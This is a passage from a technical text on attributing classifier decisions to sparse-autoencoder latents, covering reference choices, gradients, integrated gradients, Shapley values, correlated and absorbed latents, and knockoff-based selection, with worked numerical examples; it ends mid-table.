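The calculation can also be approximate. Exact Shapley values require up to $2^n$ evaluations of the classifier for $n$ features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Deep SHAP, a shortcut for neural networks, works layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results depend on how the network computes its function. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, each input's Shapley value is 1/3. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4 each and gives $x_3$ 1/2.

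Shapley values are the only practical importance scores for a decision tree. The tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and isn't useful for scoring features. Shapley values avoid this problem, and a fast algorithm computes them exactly for trees.

### Why three of the scores coincide on a linear classifier

In a logistic regression, the gradient of the logit with respect to latent $i$ is $\beta_i$ at every input, so gradient times (input minus reference) is $\beta_i(h_i - r_i)$. Integrated gradients gives the same score because it averages a constant gradient. The Shapley value is also the same, because it averages over all orders of switching the latents from reference to input, and switching latent $i$ changes the logit by $\beta_i(h_i - r_i)$ in every order.

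Perfect agreement among all three on a logistic regression therefore confirms only that the software works. Xie and Al-Moubayed present the agreement as a check on their code.

Consider a film-review classifier with three latents:

$$s = -0.5 + 2.0\,\text{praise} + 1.0\,\text{award} - 1.5\,\text{boredom}$$

In the review to be explained, the praise latent has activation 1 and the other two are off.

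| Latent | Weight | Activation | Training mean | Score, mean as reference | Score, zero as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise | 2.0 | 1 | 0.3 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| award | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| boredom | −1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | +1.8 | +2.0 |

The scores add up to the rise in the logit from −0.3 to 1.5 when the reference is the training mean, and from −0.5 to 1.5 when the reference is zero. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models but print the starting value as $b$, which is −0.5 here. The starting value has to be the logit at the reference, because adding the scores in the fifth column to −0.5 gives 1.3 instead of the review's actual logit, 1.5.

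The three methods give the same scores only if they use the same reference. If one program uses zero by default and another uses the mean of a background sample, their scores for the same linear classifier will differ as much as the last two columns do.

They must also explain the logit, not the probability, because the probability is a curved function of the latents. In this example, the probability of "positive" rises from 0.43 at the training mean to 0.82. The praise latent's contribution to that rise is 0.21 by gradient times (input minus reference), 0.305 by integrated gradients and 0.307 by Shapley values. The gradient method gives a lower value because the logistic curve is already flattening at 0.82.

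### Credit for latents that are off

In the table, the boredom latent gets +0.6, the second-largest share of the credit, even though it did not fire. The score compares this review with the average review, where the latent is somewhat active. Because the classifier penalises boredom, its absence counts in this review's favour. With a zero reference, the latent would get no credit, because its activation would be the same in the review and the reference.

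Most latents are off in any given text, so the choice of reference affects most of the scores. A zero reference seems better for explaining an individual decision with a sentence like "flagged because these latents fired". Only active latents get a score, which shortens the list, and with maximum pooling one can trace each of them to a passage. One can't do this for a latent that didn't fire, such as the boredom latent. In image classifiers, a zero reference causes trouble because a black pixel can itself be part of the picture, as Sarpong and Commey note. Zero is a more natural reference for latents, since the SAE assigns it when it detects nothing.

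Xie and Al-Moubayed instead used the training mean as the reference. About 87% of their latents' activations were zero, and a zero reference would have given all of those a score of zero, hiding cases where a feature's absence matters. For example, Bricken and colleagues' classifier associated academic formatting with harmlessness, so a prompt that lacks this formatting but is otherwise average gets a higher harm score than the average prompt. A zero reference would attribute none of that difference to the missing formatting.

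The mean may be a value that no text has. For example, a latent with a mean of 0.3 may fire at 3 in a tenth of the texts and be off in the rest. This is harmless for a linear classifier, because scoring the review against each training text and averaging the results gives exactly the same numbers as using the mean. But a neural network may respond oddly to an input with thousands of faintly active latents, so averaging scores against real reference texts is safer there. The mean also depends on the choice of texts. Computing it from reviews of prize-winning films, where the award latent might average 0.9, would lower that latent's score for our review from −0.2 to −0.9 with no change in the classifier.

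A more specific reference can be better than either. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan against a reference that shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features, so that the explanation attributes the refusal only to things the applicant could change. An explanation of why one review scored higher than another can use the lower-scoring review as the reference.

Potyka and colleagues would object to the award latent's score of −0.2, because raising the latent would increase the logit. They recommend the plain gradient for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs. Here the gradient is +1.0, which has the correct sign, but it would also be +1.0 for a review that mentions ten awards, so it doesn't show what distinguished this review. The −0.2 is correct as a comparison with the average review, but misleading as a prediction of how more mentions of awards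 would change the logit. Latents also don't fully meet the assumption of continuous inputs. In newer SAE designs, an activation is either zero or above a threshold, so a latent that is off cannot increase by the tiny amount that a gradient describes.

### When the classifier is not linear

The scores separate as soon as the classifier has thresholds or interactions, as a small neural network does. Take two latents $a$ and $b$, both with activation 1, a reference of zero and the classifier

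$$s = \text{ReLU}(2a - 1) + 1.2\,b$$

The gradient for $a$ at this input is 2, so gradient times input ranks $a$ first, with scores of 2 for $a$ and 1.2 for $b$. These scores add up to 3.2, although the logit rose by only 2.2. The first half of $a$'s rise from 0 to 1 has no effect, because $2a - 1$ is still negative. Integrated gradients averages a gradient of 0 over that half of the path and 2 over the other half, giving $a$ a score of 1. Shapley values also give $a$ a score of 1, since switching $a$ on always adds 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rank $b$ first.

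Integrated gradients and Shapley values had to agree here. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that they coincide whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and also for plain products of features. They can differ when latents interact inside a threshold, as in

$$s = \text{ReLU}(a + 2b - 1)$$

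With both latents at 1, the logit is 2. Latent $a$ adds 0 if it is turned on first and 1 if it is turned on after $b$, so its Shapley value is 0.5, which leaves 1.5 for $b$. Integrated gradients raises both latents together from 0 to 1. A third of the way along, $a + 2b$ passes 1 and the gradients become 1 and 2, so the scores are 2/3 for $a$ and 4/3 for $b$.

| Score | $\text{ReLU}(2a-1)+1.2b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+2b-1)$ | What it measures |
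|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight, if linear) | 2, 1.2 | 1, 2 | Effect per unit of a tiny increase from the current value |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1.2 | 1, 2 | The same effect, extrapolated back to zero along a straight line |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 1.2 | 2/3, 4/3 | Share of the change when all latents rise together from the reference |
| Shapley value | 1, 1.2 | 0.5, 1.5 | Average change when latents switch on one by one in random order |
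| Switching off one latent | 1, 1.2 | 1, 2 | Loss when this latent alone returns to the reference |

The last row is the test for the claim that the classifier would have given a lower score without this latent. For a linear classifier and a shared reference, it gives the same numbers as integrated gradients and Shapley values. But in the second example, removing $a$ lowers the logit by 1, twice its Shapley value. The drops from removing each latent separately add up to 3, although the whole logit is only 2, because each latent depends on the other for part of its effect. A claim such as "without this latent, the logit would have been 1 lower" should therefore be checked by switching the latent off and measuring the change, not by reading a SHAP plot.

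Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ more. Suppose a classifier detects dangerous instructions by taking the smaller of two latents' activations, one for chemicals and one for instructions, which a small ReLU network can do. With chemicals at 1, instructions at 3 and a zero reference, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the chemicals latent because its activation is the smaller one all along the path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each latent half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this case for abstract variables, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

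Integrated gradients and Shapley values each come with a proof that no other method has a certain set of desirable properties, so these proofs don't show which method to use either. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two sets differ in one property. Integrated gradients guarantees that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. Shapley values guarantee that if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's score never falls either. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216, integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

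The reference matters even more than in a linear classifier because it can determine which latent gets the credit for an interaction. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Both features get 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but $x_2$ gets all the credit when the reference is (1, 0). If $x_1$ represented chemicals and $x_2$ instructions, the explanation would be "both" relative to an empty text and "the instructions" relative to a text that already discusses chemicals.

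Feng and colleagues also tested how much the choice of method matters in practice. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated examples of known functions and explained 100 inputs with both methods. The two sets of explanations differed only modestly, even for a function with several kinds of interaction, and they concluded that the choice depends on "convenience and applicability". Their simulations had at most eight features, so they are weak evidence about classifiers with hundreds of latents.

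### One text or many

All of these scores apply to a single text. To describe the classifier as a whole, analysts average them over many texts, and the result depends on whether they keep the signs. For a linear classifier and $M$ texts, the signed average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_i\,(h_{m,i} - r_i) = \beta_i\,(\bar h_i - r_i)$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the latent's mean over those texts. If the reference is the mean of similar texts, then $\bar h_i \approx r_i$ and every latent scores close to zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Suppose the praise latent has activation 1 in 30% of reviews and is off in the others. Its score is +1.4 in the 30% and −0.6 in the 70%, which averages to exactly zero. Averaging the magnitudes gives 0.84.

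Xie and Al-Moubayed average signed scores over 2,000 held-out sentences and use the mean of 100 training sentences as the reference. Both samples come from the same collection of film reviews, so for their logistic regression each averaged score is a weight multiplied by the difference between two estimates of the same mean. Most of that difference is sampling noise, and a different set of 100 reference sentences might well produce a different ranking.

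Averaging magnitudes avoids the cancellation but loses the sign of each latent's effect. It also favours latents that fire often. A latent with weight 8 that fires at 1 in one text out of a hundred has an average magnitude of only 0.16 against the mean reference, far below the praise latent's 0.84, but it multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000 whenever it fires. It could be the most important latent in a classifier for rare dangerous prompts, and a top-ten list based on averages could leave it out. Averaging over only the flagged texts would raise its score.

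Some comparisons remove the scores' signs before any averaging. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of scoring methods for tabular data, takes the absolute value of every score and rescales them to add up to 1. For our review, praise, award and boredom would get 0.64, 0.09 and 0.27, and a reader could not tell that award had lowered the logit.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, started the systematic study of conflicts between importance methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said methods disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all ignored differences in the scores themselves because they thought the methods' scales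 weren't comparable.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method scored highest. Most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position on both lists. On a reoffending dataset with only seven features, gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, while the plain gradient disagreed with both. The investment example would lead us to expect this, since the plain gradient leaves out the feature's value and the other two include it.

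In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that one explanation better matched their intuition (32%), and that SHAP and the similar method LIME suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky for latents with readable descriptions, because it favours whichever score ranks the most sensible-sounding description first.

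Krishna and colleagues suspected that complex models make the true explanation harder for every method to find, so each method fails in a different way. Later work attributes more of the disagreement to unstated choices. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the reference changes. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that if methods differ in their reference, their path from reference to input or their definition of an absent feature, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and is not informative about the model.

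If gradient times (input minus reference) and integrated gradients use the same reference and still differ, the logit cannot be linear between the reference and the input. The analyst then knows that no single weight in the classifier describes the latent's effect on the logit.

Many researchers still treat agreement between methods as reassuring. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses both integrated gradients and SHAP to compare text classifiers' explanations with human ones, on the grounds that agreement between the two methods makes the conclusions less likely to be artefacts of one. This is reasonable protection against a bug or a poor approximation, but not against errors the methods share, such as a badly chosen reference. The two methods would also agree on a nearly linear classifier anyway.

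*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a goal of a model's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. One way for a network to meet this goal is to become more nearly linear around its inputs, which would make its scores easier to interpret. But the scores would still describe only the classifier. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores which agreed with one another were poor predictors of the effects of intervening on the language model.

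## Correlated latents: how credit is divided

Suppose two latents, A and B, always have equal activations, and a classifier's logit rises by 3 when both activations are 1. The training data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. Weights of (3, 0), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) give the same prediction for every text, but an explanation based on (3, 0) would credit A alone, while one based on (5, −2) would present B as evidence against the class.

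The penalty used in training may determine which pair of weights the classifier learns. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, which gives 9, 9, 4.5 and 29 for the four pairs, so it selects the even split. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, which gives 3, 3, 3 and 7. This rules out (5, −2) but leaves the other three tied, so the order of the columns or a random seed may decide which latent appears in the explanation.

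Penalties also favour latents with large activations. If B fires at 2 whenever A fires at 1, a weight of 1.5 on B adds as much to the classifier's output as a weight of 3 on A. The L1 penalty then puts all the weight on B, while the L2 penalty gives B 80% of the combined contribution. Rescaling the latents to equal variance before training removes this effect.

Latents that are not exact duplicates can still correlate strongly, either because the SAE has split one concept among several latents or because two concepts occur in the same texts. The data then only weakly determine how the weight is divided between the latents. In an ordinary linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.99$ the variance is about 50 times larger, although the data still determine the sum of the weights well.

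Each of the four explanations is faithful to its own classifier. With weights of (3, 0), for example, switching A off lowers the logit by 3. But retraining the classifier might give weights of (0, 3), and the correct explanation would then name B instead. So "flagged because A fired" may depend on which weights training happened to produce.

### Large weights on latents without signal

Correlation can also give a large weight to a latent that carries no information about the class. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings. One channel measures the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and another measures only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel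 gets as large a weight as the first only because it lets the classifier subtract the disturbance.

Suppose a toxicity classifier uses one latent that fires on both insults and text in capitals, and another that fires only on capitals. Even if capitals are equally common in toxic and harmless texts, the classifier will give the capitals latent a negative weight to offset the insult latent's response to capitals. A reader might wrongly conclude that capitals are a sign that a text is harmless.

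A latent without signal can even get a larger weight than one with signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different means on $x_1$ but the same mean on $x_2$, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for $x_1$ alone.

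Their remedy is to report an activation pattern alongside the weights. For a classifier with a single logit $s(h)$, latent $i$'s entry in the pattern is

$$a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h_i,\, s(h))}{\operatorname{Var}(s(h))}$$

The weight $\beta_i$ specifies how the classifier uses the latent, while the pattern measures how strongly the latent's activation varies with the classifier's output. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is (1, 0) because the disturbance is unrelated to the output. For the duplicates A and B, the pattern is (1/3, 1/3) for all four pairs of weights, since they all produce the same logits.

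Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated 64-channel datasets in which they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. A sparse list of weights is easier to read, but it may still include the wrong inputs.

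Each channel's covariance with the class label did about as well as the activation patterns. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which Kantamneni and colleagues used to choose latents before training. An analyst who chooses latents this way may already have most of the information in the pattern.

The pattern can't replace the weights in an explanation of the classifier, though. With weights of (3, 0), A and B have the same pattern entry, but switching B off doesn't change the score. The negative weight on the capitals latent also correctly describes the classifier, which would give a higher score if that latent were off, but it doesn't show what toxic texts contain.

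Non-linear classifiers have the same problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*) built a task with three inputs. Two carry hidden signals contaminated by noise, and the third contains only that noise. The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. LIME, KernelSHAP and plain gradients all gave the noise input substantial importance. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, starts from one of these explanations and computes an activation pattern from nearby training examples. This reduced the noise input's importance almost to zero. PatternLocal needs enough training examples close to the one being explained, and these may be hard to find with hundreds of latents.

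### Shapley values under correlation

Computing a Shapley value requires an assumption about the latents that have not yet been set to their actual values. The interventional version fills them in with values from other texts and ignores any correlation with the latents already set. The conditional version averages only over texts that match the latents already set. "Interventional" here refers to changing the classifier's inputs, not the language model's activations.

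Suppose A and B both have an activation of 1 in 30% of texts and 0 in the rest, and both are active in the text to be explained.

| Weights of A and B | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 2.1, 0 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 0, 3 | 0, 2.1 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 5, −2 | 3.5, −1.4 | 1.05, 1.05 |

The interventional values follow the weights, so they are as arbitrary as the weights. The conditional values don't depend on how the weight is divided between the latents, because learning that either latent fired reveals the whole logit. But they give half the credit to a latent even when its weight is zero.

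Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The conditional values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with the inputs the model used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting an unused input can be useful for finding proxies, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race in lending decisions.

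An unused feature can receive considerable credit even when its correlation with a used feature is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that outputs $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and does not use a second feature, $x_2$. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ 90% of the time, then for an input where both are 1, the conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, while the interventional values are 0.5 and 0.

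Interventional values have a different weakness because they require the classifier's output for unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the required inputs lie far from the training data. A and B never fire separately, but the calculation requires the logit for inputs where only one fires. A linear classifier's output is still predictable for such inputs, but a small neural network has learned nothing about them and could output almost anything.

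Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends interventional values for nearly all purposes, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. They cite another that prefers conditional values for risk management, because interventional values rely on unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they test both cases.

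"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and conditional Shapley values in two experiments. The first trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. The second used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. An L1-penalised model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did.

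They got a similar benefit more simply with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. It shares weight among correlated genes during training, so even its interventional values recovered more of the true genes. Training it took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Their method for conditional values also assumes that inputs are normally distributed, which isn't true of latents that are mostly zero.

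The interventional version is the right one for claiming that a classifier would have given a lower score without a particular latent. An elastic net or an activation pattern is better for finding out which concepts distinguish the classes.

Neither the interventional nor the conditional Shapley value solves the heartbeat problem. Assume that $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The interventional values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 when $s = 1$ and $d = 0$, but 2 and −1 when $s = d = 1$. The conditional values are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case, and 1 and 0 in the second. The heartbeat channel $x_2$ gets credit in the first case because its value of zero shows that the high reading in $x_1$ did not come from the heartbeat.

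### Refitting and scoring groups

Retraining a classifier is a simple way to check whether an explanation depends on an accident of training. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) rank latents by what they call persistence, for instance to find which features of speech make comments at Californian council meetings seem civil. They select the latents that differ most between classes, keeping between 16 and 256 at a time, train an L1-penalised logistic regression on each selection, and rank the latents by absolute weight. A latent's persistence is its median rank across these regressions.

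This measures how much a latent's rank depends on the number of other latents available, but not how much it depends on the particular texts in the training set. To measure that, an analyst can draw perhaps 100 new training sets from the original texts with replacement, repeat the selection and training on each, and report the range of each latent's rank. The analyst should also shuffle the order of the latents each time, because a solver that updates weights in a fixed order may give more weight to the same duplicate in every run, making an arbitrary choice look stable.

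Median ranks can mislead when different duplicates rank first in different runs. If A ranks first in 45% of the runs, B ranks first in another 45%, and each has weight zero whenever the other ranks first, both will have poor median ranks although the classifier nearly always relies on one of them. A stable rank also doesn't show that a latent carries signal. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the large weights on channels without signal recurred across datasets and would have passed a significance test.

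The SAE itself is another source of variation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs repeatedly with different random seeds and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. Together, however, they often covered a set of directions that did reappear, and each SAE divided those directions differently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a latent's stability to how closely other latents surround it.

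These results are a reason to score related latents as a group. In a linear classifier, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. With a zero reference, the group of A and B gets a score of 3 under all four pairs of weights. Grouping the two heartbeat channels gives $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the disturbance cancels out. In a neural network, one can switch off the whole group and measure the change in the logit. This also avoids inputs where A fires without B.

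Grouping correlated latents makes the explanation less specific. For example, "flagged because of latents about insults and capitals" doesn't show which of the two mattered. The analyst also has to decide how strongly latents must correlate to be grouped, and should do so before looking at the scores. Otherwise, it is easy to choose groups that produce a pleasing explanation.

### Selecting latents with knockoffs

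With hundreds of candidate latents, some will appear related to the class label by chance. Knockoffs, introduced in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), are artificial copies of the features that serve as a control group. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original but contains no further information about the label. The method selects a feature only if it scores clearly higher than its copy. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended the method to any relationship between features and label, and to data with more features than examples. The guarantee on the false discovery rate then requires the analyst to know the distribution of the features.

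Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to the latents of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as follows:

1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, through the model and recorded 32,768 latents at one layer. The analysis kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because estimating their correlations reliably requires more sentences than latents.
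2. Enkhbayar estimated the latents' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and generated a knockoff of each from a normal distribution. The knockoffs have the same covariances as the originals, except that the covariance between a latent and its own knockoff is lower by an amount $c$.
3. An L1-penalised logistic regression then predicted the sentiment label from all 1,024 columns.
4. Each latent received the statistic $W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde\beta_i|$, its own absolute weight minus its knockoff's. An irrelevant latent should be equally likely to have a positive or a negative $W_i$, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance.
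5. The cutoff was the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : W_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i : W_i \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 latents were above it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents were below −0.158. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents encode sentiment, while the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

Knockoffs test whether a latent helps to predict the label when all the other latents are known, and this conclusion goes beyond that. If A and B are exact duplicates, neither improves the prediction once the other is known, so both count as irrelevant even if they are the best sentiment detectors in the model. The heartbeat channel counts as relevant because knowing the disturbance helps to recover the signal. Knockoffs may therefore select a latent that carries no sentiment information by itself and reject one that carries a great deal.

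Selection also does not show that a latent is part of the "real computational patterns" that Enkhbayar hopes to identify. The procedure never intervenes on Pythia, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) likewise points out that controlling selection errors does not test the effects of interventions. Its analysis of the gap between selection and intervention effects includes an omitted-variable term for activations that vary together in the data but not under the intervention.

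Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so the proportion of false discoveries in any one selection can be higher. Knockoffs are random, so another seed could produce a different selection, and the study used only one seed. The reported "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4 is also weak evidence, because it compares the average $W_i$ of the selected latents with the average size of $W_i$ among the rejected ones, and latents were selected for having a large $W_i$.

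Under the method's assumptions, irrelevant latents have negative $W_i$ about half the time, and those negative values are needed to set the cutoff. The paper nevertheless describes latents with strongly negative $W_i$ as misleading.

A more serious problem is that the knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution. Enkhbayar says at one point that the guarantee doesn't require normality, although the abstract acknowledges that the normal distribution is an approximation. One of the highest-ranked latents fired on only 5.2% of the sentences and was zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so it is easy to tell from the original.

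It is hard to predict how much this matters. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, confirm that the exact guarantee disappears when the assumed distribution is wrong. They prove that Gaussian knockoffs can still control the false discovery rate in large samples if the importance measure depends only on means and covariances. The proof does not cover Enkhbayar's measure, the weights of an L1-penalised logistic regression, because those weights depend on more than means and covariances. In Fan, Gao and colleagues' tests on HIV mutation data, which are far from normal, the error rate stayed near the target in almost all cases. But *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) reports that Gaussian knockoffs failed to control false discoveries on sparse data and on data with many extreme values.

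*Deep Knockoffs* also describes a check that would suit this case. The analyst keeps the real latent activations, chooses some latents to be relevant, and generates artificial labels from those latents. Because the relevant latents are known, the analyst can run the procedure many times and measure the actual rate of false discoveries. Enkhbayar does not report such a check.

Near-duplicate latents also limit how much the knockoffs can differ from the originals. Enkhbayar sets $c$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, up to a maximum of 0.95. For two latents with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, so $c$ is at most 0.02 and each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The regression can barely separate the two, so even a relevant latent may not score higher than its knockoff.

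Since the same $c$ applies to all 512 latents, one pair of near-duplicates weakens the test for every other latent. A single latent with very low variance has a similar effect, because the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest variance and Enkhbayar does not rescale the latents. Many of the 383 rejected latents may therefore be relevant but impossible for the test to detect. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups of latents first and then testing within them. If near-duplicates were in one group, the test could detect that the group matters, even if the data can't determine which member matters.

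## Split and absorbed concepts

Grouping correlated latents misses some cases in which several latents share a concept. SAE training often splits one general latent into several specific ones that rarely fire on the same token, so their activations are not positively correlated. Training can also cause absorption, in which the general latent remains but does not fire where a more specific one does.

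### Why sparsity rewards narrow latents

An SAE could represent a comma with two latents, one for punctuation in general and one for whatever distinguishes commas, or with a single comma latent whose decoder direction includes both. The two solutions reconstruct the input equally well, but the training objective favours the second because it needs only one active latent. The general latent disappears if every punctuation mark gets its own latent of this kind. If only some marks do, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on those marks.

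Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a simple case. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word never occurs without its first letter, so the activation vector for "short" is $u + v$. The SAE has two latents, and $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption from 0 to 1:

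| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ | $1-\delta$ |
| "short" | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ | $1$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so an L1 penalty on them is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". The proof assumes that the second decoder direction can be longer than 1. Many SAEs fix its length at 1, so the "short" latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The total still falls, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

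Newer SAEs often have no L1 penalty and keep only the strongest activations. Absorption is still an advantage in these SAEs because it allows another latent to be active. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training such an SAE on artificial data with known features.

Absorption can also be partial. In another of their artificial datasets, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent fired at 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone and at 0.67 when both features occurred. A linear classifier would give the general latent a third less credit when both occurred, although the general feature was just as present.

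### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a probe for each letter on the raw activations at that word, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

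At layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activations.

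The researchers then ablated the latents active on "short" one at a time and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information carried by a latent that appears to represent the word "short".

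They also found ordinary splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm if the reader notices both latents. An exception for "short" is worse because the concept gives no reason to expect it.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, several hundred in all, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The paper's measure of absorption misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents together, because it counts a case only if the general latents are completely off and a single other latent has a clearly dominant effect. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer.

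### What splitting does to a ranking

Suppose a linear classifier uses two concepts. Concept A is active in 40% of texts and has weight 2, and concept B is active in 20% and has weight 1.5. Every nonzero activation is 1. Another SAE splits A into four latents that never overlap, each active in 10% of texts.

| Latent | On in | Weight | Average score, zero as reference | Average magnitude, mean as reference |
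|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsplit | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B | 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Each quarter of A | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

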